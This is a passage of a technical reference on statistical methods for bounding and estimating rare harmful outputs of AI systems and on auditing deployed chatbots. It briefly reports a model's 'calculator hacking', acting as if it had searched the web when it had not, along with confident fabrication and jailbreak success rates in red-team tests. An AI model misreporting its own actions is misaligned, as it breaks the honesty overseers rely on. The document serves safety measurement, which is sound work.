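Tangri and Calliess tested Canary in three simulated environments. In EcoAnt, a walking robot has to move forward quickly on a limited battery. In PointGoal, an agent heads for a target while avoiding hazardous areas. In IcyLake, the agent crosses a small grid and receives a penalty of 1 for each visit to an icy tile.

Each method was trained 30 times per environment with different random seeds. PPO, a standard training method, has no safety constraint. CPO counts violations, while CPPO and CVaR-CPO limit CVaR. Each cell of the table gives the average violation rate in the second half of training, the share of runs whose rate was at most 2%, and the average reward.

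| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |
| CPO | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.0 |
| PPO | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate in every environment, but in PointGoal it only tied with CVaR-CPO on the share of safe runs. In both PointGoal and IcyLake, four of its 30 runs broke the 2% rule. The IcyLake average of 1.6% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs, so at least one run must have been far above 2%. An engineer who trains and deploys a single agent would care more about this variation than about the average.

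Canary's safety greatly reduced its reward. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, it earned about 6% of PPO's reward, though PPO broke the limit in more than half of its episodes. CPO, a closer comparison, violated the limit 3.0% of the time in EcoAnt and earned two and a half times Canary's reward.

The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a smoother signal from the benefit of a stricter target. Cantelli's formula sets a target well below 2%, while CPO overshoots its target of 2%. CPO with a 1% target might also have been safe, perhaps with more reward, but the comparison didn't include such a run. The violation rate fluctuated less under Canary than under any other method, which supports the case for the smoother signal. This advantage was large in EcoAnt but tiny in IcyLake, where CVaR-CPO was almost as steady. Tuning is unlikely to explain the results, since only CPPO had its settings chosen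 by a search.

### The bound and the outcome

Canary kept the average violation rate below 2% in all three environments, but Cantelli's inequality guaranteed this in only one of them, and only for some runs. No run in EcoAnt or PointGoal settled within the Cantelli constraint, which requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The median distance was 6.1 standard deviations in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal.

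| | EcoAnt | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance, in standard deviations | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Cantelli limit at that distance | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| One-sided VP limit at that distance | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Average violation rate | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Order of magnitude for a normal distribution | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |

The rates in these two environments are low because Cantelli's inequality is conservative. In IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs satisfied the constraint. In a separate IcyLake test with a higher cost limit, 500 seeds and a range of values for ε, violation rates settled at between a quarter and half of the chosen threshold.

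VP would have required only 4.6 standard deviations for a 2% limit. The median run exceeded this number in both EcoAnt and PointGoal. If the distribution of total costs has a single peak, a VP version of Canary might have allowed the agent to earn more reward. Tangri and Calliess did not test this.

They calculate that a normal distribution with the same mean and variance understates the realised violation rate by a factor of about 2 million in EcoAnt and 30,000 in PointGoal. In PointGoal, Cantelli's limit is about three and a half times the realised rate, which is close for a bound that assumes nothing about the distribution's shape. An agent that usually avoids the hazards but occasionally gets stuck in one would produce costs distributed somewhat like Cantelli's two-point worst case.

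### Why rare harms lose the advantage

Cantelli's formula gives a steadier estimate than counting only if costs are usually above zero. Tangri and Calliess call costs dense if the share of episodes with any cost is larger than ε, and sparse otherwise. Battery use is dense because almost every movement uses some power, but many harms are sparse. If one conversation in 500 causes any loss, an audit of 1,000 will contain about two losses, and the auditor has to estimate the mean and variance from those two. For a yes/no harm, the conversations with a score above zero are exactly the ones that counting would use, so Cantelli's formula gives no steadier an estimate.

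Dense costs are not sufficient either, because the proof also assumes that no small group of episodes dominates the average of C² or C⁴ among the episodes with a cost. The earlier chatbot with the rare million-dollar loss breaks this assumption, even if every other conversation costs a few dollars, which makes its costs dense. With 1,000 conversations, the typical error in estimating its average squared cost is about ten times the average itself, the same relative error as when estimating the frequency of the rare loss by counting.

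*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead uses extreme value theory to model extreme costs directly, because a limit on average cost does not account for them. Training then depends on estimates of the tail, and Zhou found such estimates to be fragile for toxicity scores.

Canary's theoretical guarantee would not protect against a missing rare cost. It limits how far a single training update can push the agent past the constraint, but it does not account for errors in the estimated moments. The limit is also proportional to √(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ)², where δ caps the size of the update and γ is the weight given to each step's cost relative to the step before. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this factor is about 1,400. The experiments used γ = 1, which makes the factor infinite. The evidence that Canary's agents were safe therefore comes from counting violations in simulation,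 where failures are harmless and extra episodes are easy to run.

### Coverage of prediction sets

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) applies Cantelli's inequality to a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each input, built to contain the right answer at a stated rate, such as 95%. That rate is an average over inputs, so the sets might contain the right answer 99% of the time for easy photographs and 60% for blurred ones.

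Colombo bounds how common such weak spots can be. An input's miss rate is the probability that its set omits the right answer. If the average miss rate is at most 5%, the Bhatia–Davis inequality implies that the variance of the miss rate across inputs is at most 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The next table gives the coverage that at least 90% of inputs must have.

| Method | Guaranteed coverage for 90% of inputs |
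|---|---|
| Markov | 50% |
| Cantelli, with the variance at its ceiling of 0.0475 | 30% |
| Cantelli, with a variance of 0.01 | 65% |

Here, Cantelli's inequality gives a better guarantee than Markov's only if the variance is below 0.0225. Colombo estimated the variance for four conformal methods on each of four datasets, and the average estimates were between 0.007 and 0.015. If those estimates were exact, Cantelli's inequality would give the better guarantee in every case.

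The plotted bounds assume no sampling error. Colombo also proves a version that allows for it by adding 3t to the estimated variance, a correction that fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²) for n test inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the correction adds 0.13, which alone is far above the largest variance at which Cantelli's bound beats Markov's. If the estimated variance were 0.01, Cantelli's bound would need about 106,000 inputs to beat Markov's with this correction, but only about 860 with the sharper form of Maurer and Pontil's limit on the standard deviation.

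Both figures assume that the user knows the exact miss rate for each input, which is harder to obtain. Colombo estimates it from the nearest neighbours in a separate dataset and acknowledges that no finite sample can guarantee the size of the error without further assumptions. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the dataset's size, or six for 1,000 examples. Even if every input had exactly 95% coverage, chance would give these estimates a variance of about 0.008, about as large as many of the published values. This noise makes the bound overstate the risk. Averaging over neighbours can also hide a small cluster of inputs with poor coverage, which would make the bound understate the risk.

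## Experiments that estimate failures rarer than the sample

After 1,000 clean scores, the counting bound is 0.30%, and by the mixture argument no method that uses only those scores can reliably report less. Several recent experiments arrive at far lower figures, some below one in a million, because they add information from outside the sample. They use the probabilities inside the model, a second model that fails more often, or a graded score that rises on the way to a failure. Most of the results are estimates, which can be too low, while Cantelli's inequality and VP give upper limits. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

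### Extrapolating from the most vulnerable queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that got a harmless answer in the audit may get a harmful one next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. This gives each query a graded score instead of a yes/no result, so an audit with no failures can still show which queries were most likely to produce one.

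They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that, near the top, the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ follows

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a below 0.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. One query in n should then score above −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign on b.)

Under this relation, if p is the elicitation probability of the worst query in n, −log p shrinks as a power of n. Suppose p is 10⁻⁸ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. Ten times as many queries halved the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen no failure.

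The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The largest values of many distributions tend towards a Gumbel distribution, which has an exponential upper tail. They can also tend towards one of two other forms. The paper's case for Gumbel is an analogy with how training loss falls as models get more training.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. For four models, they used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They also made two related forecasts and compared all three with a log-normal fit to the whole test set. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

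| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Probability of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Most forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had smaller errors than this, and 72% were within a factor of ten. Among forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. But 34% of the straight-line forecasts were too low, which is the error that most concerns an auditor.

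In most of these runs, the "bad answer" was one fixed sentence, because a model can compute the probability of a given sentence in a single pass. Real harmful answers can be worded in many ways, so a smaller test sampled 100 or 500 whole answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but at 100 answers per query, a test set of 1,000 queries requires 100,000 answers.

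*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) states the two assumptions behind the forecast. The first is that the line stays straight up to deployment scale, which it does not for scores with a normal, log-normal, Pareto or bounded tail. The second is that the test set includes the kinds of query that score highest in deployment. In the paper's check on natural prompts, the highest deployment scores lay above the fitted line. Ten points are also very few, since Zhou found tail fits unstable with hundreds.

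The mixture argument also applies to the second assumption, with queries in place of conversations. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, 1,000 test queries have a 90% chance of including none, while 90,000 deployment queries will include about nine. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same source and never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead.

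### Sampling from a more failure-prone model

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which the failure is common and then corrects for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a model answers a given query harmfully. They draw k answers from a version of the model that they have altered to misbehave more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, let q(x) be the same probability for the altered model, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if not. The estimate is

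(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives harmful answer A once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it once in five. Each A gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are A, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. The typical error is 9% of that rate. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million answers for the same accuracy, and 500 answers from the original model would contain no A 95% of the time.

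The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but a single run can still be far off. Suppose there is also a harmful answer B, which the original model gives three times in 10,000 and the altered model only once in 100,000. The true rate of harm is now 0.0004. About 199 runs in 200 contain no B and give an estimate of roughly 0.0001, a quarter of the true rate. The remaining run contains a B with a weight of 30 and gives an estimate of at least 0.06. The average over all runs is right, but an auditor does only one run, sees about 100 harmful answers and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

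Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by blending the original model into the altered one at every token (a word or part of a word), and by switching back to the original partway through the answer. They then search for the settings that make the estimates vary least. With blending, any answer the original model could give remains possible, but its weight can still be large. Even if the original supplies 90% of the blend, the weight of a 100-token answer can reach 0.9⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000.

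The experiments used five open-weight models and the 313 queries of StrongREJECT. With one answer per query, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries. With 10,000 answers per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling with 1,000 answers mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000, and overall it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

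The direct estimates are an unreliable reference for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 answers contains no harmful answer 37% of the time, and the comparison left out every query for which that happened. Much smaller estimates, such as the paper's 5 × 10⁻¹², have no direct check.

A precise estimate for one wording may also be a poor guide to the risk from users, who phrase the same request in many ways. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the queries without trying to trick the target, the estimated risk of one query for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. But they describe splitting the rewordings at random, so nearly every query in the second group probably resembled one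 in the first, which would make this an easier test than predicting the risk on new topics.

The same technique can work on inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) presents a method that learns which inputs tend to make a model fail and samples more of those. Its relative standard errors are about 1% at error rates of 0.1% to 0.01%. At the lower rate, direct sampling would need about 100 million inputs for that accuracy. For much rarer failures, the search may find no inputs that cause them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied small models at probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and found that existing methods of this kind often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest targets. An auditor could easily mistake a zero estimate for good news, as with the plug-in bound.

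### Proving that a risk is at least so large

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible answers to a prompt form a tree, and the probability of each answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The method in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* searches part of the tree for a single prompt and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds.

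Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.001 and then gives harmful instructions with probability 0.2, so that this branch has probability 0.0002. If the search finds one more harmful branch, with probability 0.00005, the model answers harmfully with probability at least 0.00025, a lower limit that holds without a confidence level. The branches do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added, and any harmful branch the search missed can only raise the total.

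The same search cannot prove that a risk is small, because every branch it has not explored might be harmful. To show that the risk is at most 1%, it would have to find harmless answers that together make up 99% of the probability. Even if every token had a probability of 0.9, a 128-token answer would have a probability of about 1.4 in a million.

The model's internal activations guide the search towards harmful branches. Poor guidance makes the lower limit looser but still valid. The proof assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This always holds if harm is defined by a list of forbidden keywords, but it might not hold if a classifier labels the answers, because the label could change when another sentence is added.

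The experiments covered four prompts with ten settings each and allowed each method 1,000 tokens. Direct sampling found no harmful answer in any of the 40 cases. Its Clopper–Pearson intervals ran from 0 to between 3.8% and 28%, and were this wide because 1,000 tokens produced only about 11 to 95 answers. In 38 cases, the search gave a lower limit above zero, ranging from 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

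A lower limit of 10⁻³⁴ on the risk is of no practical use. The highest limit could be useful, since it would prove that the model had broken a rule requiring a risk below 1 in 10 million on that prompt. Each limit applies only to the settings used. For one prompt, the limit was 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ when the model's choices were nearly fixed and 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ at a more random setting.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

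Ten heads in a row are rare, but each further head has an even chance. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) uses coin flips to introduce subset simulation, which engineers developed for the failure of structures. The method places the failure F at the end of a chain of nested events, F₁ ⊃ F₂ ⊃ … ⊃ Fₘ = F, and multiplies:

P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

To apply it to an AI system, one needs a score for how close each output comes to failure.

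1. Draw N inputs at random and score the outputs.
2. Set a threshold that a tenth of the scores exceed, and keep the inputs behind them.
3. Make small random changes to those inputs until there are N again. Accept the changes by a rule that preserves the original distribution of inputs, and reject any that drop below the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the failure level, then multiply the shares.

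If subset simulation has four stages that each keep a tenth of the samples, and 30% of the last group fail, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. Estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million samples by direct sampling. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *SCARCE* that subset simulation needs about 100,000.

This saving depends on a score that rises as inputs get closer to every important kind of failure. If a chatbot fails only when a user types one exact phrase, the score does not rise as inputs get closer to that phrase, so the stages would move towards other failures and miss this one.

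Engineers usually design the score by hand. Wang and colleagues instead learn it from labelled failures and normal cases, by measuring where each input or answer falls in a neural network's internal representation. They first tested how often small random disturbances change a classifier's reading of handwritten digits. Over 100 images, the true rate averaged 0.40%. The five best versions of their score came very close to this rate and used 660,820 to 714,960 queries per image, compared with a million for the brute-force reference. Traditional subset simulation used 447,160 queries but gave an estimate of 0.96%, and its average error was 400 to 500 times that of those five versions.

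The measured saving over brute force was therefore about a third, far less than the theoretical hundredfold saving. The test is better evidence of accuracy than of efficiency, because a rate of 0.4% is not especially low. At that rate, direct sampling would reach a relative error of 10% with about 25,000 samples.

In the second test, a simulated attacker tried to trick Llama-3.1-8B into breaking its safety rules and succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, depending on the turn of the conversation. Wang and colleagues made the event rare by multiplying these rates by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000. Their average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The experiment shows that the method can reproduce a fairly common failure rate after scaling it down. The method has not yet been tested on failures that are rare among the attacks themselves.

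In this test the learned score did not mark out the failures exactly, so the estimate also needed a correction. If A is the set of answers above a chosen score, then

P(failure) = P(A) · P(failure | A)/P(A | failure).

Wang and colleagues measured the two conditional probabilities on labelled examples. When they applied the same correction to another style of attack, the error was about 42%. Refitting the correction reduced the error to 2.9%. An auditor who finds no failures in the sample has none to use for fitting the correction.

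The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate is at most 1/δ times the true probability, or 20 times at 95% confidence. This limits only overestimates, so a method that always reported 0 would satisfy it, but an auditor needs a limit on underestimates. At 95% confidence, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 implies that the true probability is at least 1 in 2 million. The appendix at one point calls the reported probability "a statistically valid upper bound", which does not follow from the guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the same lower limit holds for any nonnegative estimate that is right on average, including one from importance sampling.

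Two newer methods have fewer requirements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and shift effort towards partial answers that look more likely to end in failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and responses, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models. They estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. Length provides a natural scale of severity, which many harms lack. Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts with a formula that turns random numbers into text, and they warn that their probabilities don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

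### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantelli | Graded scores with known mean and variance | Finite variance | Guaranteed upper limit |
| One-sided VP | Graded scores with known mean and variance | Finite variance and a single peak | Guaranteed upper limit |
| Extrapolation | Many answers per query, or token probabilities | The tail stays on the fitted line, and the test set includes the worst kinds of query | Estimate |
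| Importance sampling | Model weights and a judge of harm | The altered model often produces every important kind of harmful answer | Estimate |
| Partial search | Token probabilities, activations and a judge of harm | A harmful answer stays harmful | Guaranteed lower limit for one prompt |
| Staged estimation | Control over inputs or partial answers, and a score for closeness to failure | The score rises towards every important kind of failure | Estimate |

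An auditor who has to publish an upper limit cannot take one from the last four rows. Estimates are better suited to comparing two versions of a model, where an error that affects both equally matters less, or to deciding where to look for failures.

When an estimate informs a release decision, the direction of its likely error matters as much as the size. Parulekar and Liu compared their staged method with an older one that recombines parts of the model's activations as if they were independent. The older method tends to overestimate rare probabilities. When errors in either direction counted about equally, the staged method did better in two of three small models and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because of its bias. For catastrophic harms, they suggest that an auditor may reasonably prefer the estimate that tends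 to be too high.

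## Audits of deployed systems: sampling, grading and change over time

In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). For messages the figure is 0.01%. At rates this low, small errors in sampling or grading can be larger than the quantity an auditor is trying to measure. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

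### What four audits publish

OpenAI gives no sample size or interval for these rates and warns that they "may change materially" as its methods improve. The rates also measure users' distress, not harmful answers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on the number of conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Incident reports are a poor substitute, since matching reports for 2025 gave a harm count between 10,014 and 110,025, which fell to four without duplicates and composite stories.

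*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at both sides of 1,499,397 conversations, drawn at random from one week of consumer traffic on Claude.ai in December 2025. A small model screened out the irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. It found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of the full sample, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. That is about 1,140 conversations, so sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.08%.

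*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. GPT-5 graded replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the language model that Apple lets developers build into apps. They gave it 110 questions with a false premise, and it confidently made up answers to 69.1% of them. This rate is for a fixed set of test questions. If 1 in 1,000 questions from real users had a false premise, and the test questions were typical of those, false premises would lead the model to confidently make up answers to about 0.07% of all user questions.

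| Audit | Sample | Grader | Rate | Stated uncertainty | Form of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT traffic, size not given | OpenAI's own detection system | 0.01% of messages | No interval | Shares only |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1,499,397 conversations | Claude Opus 4.5, after a screen | 0.076% severe | 95% intervals | Four ordered levels |
| Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million conversations | GPT-5 | 0.035% for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 | Errors of earlier forecasts | Yes/no for each category |
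| Pandey and colleagues | 110 test questions | Fixed rules | 69.1% | 60.0% to 77.3% | Yes/no |

Moment bounds need graded scores, and only Sharma and colleagues grade severity. Their four levels are only ranked, so an auditor would have to assign them numbers, say 0 to 3. Using the VP inequality would then require the repair for coarse grades, which spreads each grade over one step. Even if every conversation were graded 0, the spread scores would have a variance of 1/12 and the severe level would start 2.5 steps above the mean, so k² would be 75 and the limit would be 0.58%, nearly eight times the measured rate. VP can't give a lower limit with four equally spaced grades. Cantelli's inequality works with coarse grades, but its plug-in limit is never below the share of conversations graded severe.

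The samples also leave out some of the people an auditor would worry about. Sharma and colleagues screened out users with malicious intent. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. They also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which someone planning to misuse ChatGPT has an obvious reason to choose.

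### Grading errors

Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, and a grader catches 90% of harmful outputs but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In a million outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. About 92% of the flags are false, and the flag rate of 0.109% is about eleven times the true rate of harm.

Let p be the true rate, r the share of harmful outputs that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The share of all outputs that it flags is

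q = rp + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f)/(r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as graders. In the example, the correction gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/0.899, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate.

When harm is rare, the correction depends almost entirely on the false-flag rate, f. Using 0.0009 for f instead of 0.001 would double the corrected rate, and using 0.0011 would make it negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected rate is negative whenever the flag rate is below the false-flag rate. Measuring f with a standard error of 10% of its value requires about 100 false flags, so people would have to check about 100,000 harmless outputs. The correction also becomes unstable when r is close to f, as *Bias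 and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the denominator is then close to 0.

Grader errors distort estimates much less when harms are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. Its grader caught 82.5% of the flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others, yet correcting for these errors moved the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%. If the true rate had been 1 in 10,000, the same grader would have given an uncorrected estimate nearly 600 times the true rate.

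The formula also assumes that the error rates measured in a validation sample hold in use. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures rule-breaking content on Pinterest every day. The system estimates r and f from human checks on a random part of the same sample, because a test set chosen for convenience can misstate both if risky content is harder to grade. Repeated ratings by the same model add little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

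Sharma and colleagues compared their grader with a person's labels on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The two agreed exactly in 74% of cases and to within one level in 96%. This is better evidence that the grader recognizes harmless conversations than that it can distinguish moderate cases from severe ones. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones and the grader marked a tenth of them severe, about half of its severe labels would be wrong. The published intervals do not account for such errors, and Sharma and colleagues say their rates are not high-precision estimates.

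For an upper limit, missed harms are the main concern. Since q is at least rp, the true rate is at most q/r, whatever f is. If 1,000 outputs produce no flags, the counting bound on q is 0.30%, so the limit on p is 0.33% when r is 90% and 1.5% when r is 20%. An r of 20% is realistic. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the grader recognised about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one dataset it flagged nothing. Without human labels, r could be 0, in which case finding no flags puts no limit on the harm rate.

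Having people check the flags usually takes less work than correcting for errors in them. In the example of a million outputs, checking about 1,090 flagged outputs would identify the 90 harms the grader caught. The ten it missed would remain undetected among nearly 999,000 unflagged outputs.

Grading error also affects the sample variance. In the yes/no example, it makes both the variance and Cantelli's limit about eleven times too high. For graded scores, the effect depends on the kind of error. In the earlier example audit, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.10 and the severe level is 0.9. Random grading noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 raises Cantelli's limit from 1.5% to 1.9%, which is harmless. A grader that avoids the ends of the scale is more dangerous. If it halves every score's distance from the mean, the limit drops to 0.39%, and the error can't be detected from the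 data.

When losses are in money, a single kind of grading error can dominate the measured variance. For the chatbot with the rare million-dollar loss, one false report of a million-dollar loss per 100,000 conversations doubles the measured variance, and a grader that never recognises the real loss removes nearly all of that variance.

### Several conversations from one user

Suppose an auditor picks 500 users at random and reads 20 conversations from each, 10,000 in total. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines the correlation ρ between texts by the same person as the share of the total variance that lies between people. If ρ is 0.3 for conversations from the same user, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, which leaves an effective sample of about 1,500. If the audit finds no harms, the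 rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the harm rate, instead of the 0.03% it would give for 10,000 independent conversations.

That figure is an approximation. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each user's harm rate comes from a beta distribution. For this audit, that model gives 0.10%. But the same correlation can also arise, for example, if a few users each meet the harm in 30% of their conversations and everyone else never does, in which case the limit is 0.18%.

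For rare harms with ρ = 0.3, no other pattern gives a higher limit than 0.18%.

*Proof.* Let a be a user's own harm rate.

1. The chance that 20 conversations with this user include a harm is a·g(a), where g(a) = 1 + (1 − a) + … + (1 − a)¹⁹.
2. Average over users, weighting each by a. The chance that a random user shows any harm is p times the weighted average of g(a). Under this weighting the average of a is almost exactly ρ when harm is rare.
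3. Since g is convex, its weighted average is at least g(0.3) = 3.33. The chance that all 500 users are clean is therefore at most (1 − 3.33p)⁵⁰⁰, which equals 5% at p = 0.18%.

A clean audit can't be used to estimate ρ, because every score is the same. The auditor can avoid this problem by counting users instead of conversations. If all 500 sampled users are clean, at most 0.60% of users would show any harm in 20 conversations, and the average user's harm rate can't be higher than that. This limit holds for every value of ρ.

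Conversations in chat logs can be strongly dependent when the same users appear repeatedly. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied how users react when a chatbot refuses a request. In the largest set of chat logs, 92.9% of 36,410 conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. In another set, allowing for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times as large, so 29,936 conversations gave that estimate about the same precision as 700 independent ones. The correction for a harm rate could be larger or smaller. Some public logs have no user identifiers, so outside auditors cannot make the correction.

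If the auditor picks 10,000 conversations at random from a log of many millions, the draws are independent for the purpose of estimating that log's harm rate, even if some users appear in it thousands of times. The intervals in Sharma and colleagues are therefore valid for the week of traffic sampled, apart from grading error. Dependence between conversations from the same user does matter when the auditor wants to predict next month's rate, because a few heavy users may leave or change their habits.

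### Change after the audit

A model can stay the same while its behaviour in use changes. Kireyev followed one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo on a public chat site. The model's refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Changes in what users asked and how risky their requests were appeared to account for the rise.

Sharma and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They also became more common within the high-risk topics, so a shift between topics cannot be the whole explanation. Other possible causes include new models, new users, greater willingness to confide in Claude, and a change in who leaves ratings.

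At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one release than between neighbouring releases, though updates to the system's instructions may have caused some of the variation within a release. An audit from a release's first week may therefore be out of date before the next release.

An auditor can adjust an old limit on the harm rate if the change since the audit can be bounded. If the model stays the same and no kind of conversation becomes more than w times as common, each kind contributes at most w times as much to the harm rate as before, so the total grows by at most a factor of w. With w = 3, a limit of 0.03% becomes 0.09%. No finite w covers a new kind of use. If a new kind makes up 1% of traffic, it could add one percentage point to the harm rate, more than thirty times the old limit.

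A developer can test a new model on old traffic before releasing it. Williams and colleagues kept the openings of real conversations and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. Differences between the test environment and the live product seem to have caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

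This method replaces the model but not the users. It also needs enough conversations to detect rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for such cases.

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the traffic into groups, takes a separate random sample from each, and weights each group's harm rate by its share of the traffic. The auditor can then sample risky groups much more heavily without biasing the estimate of the overall harm rate.

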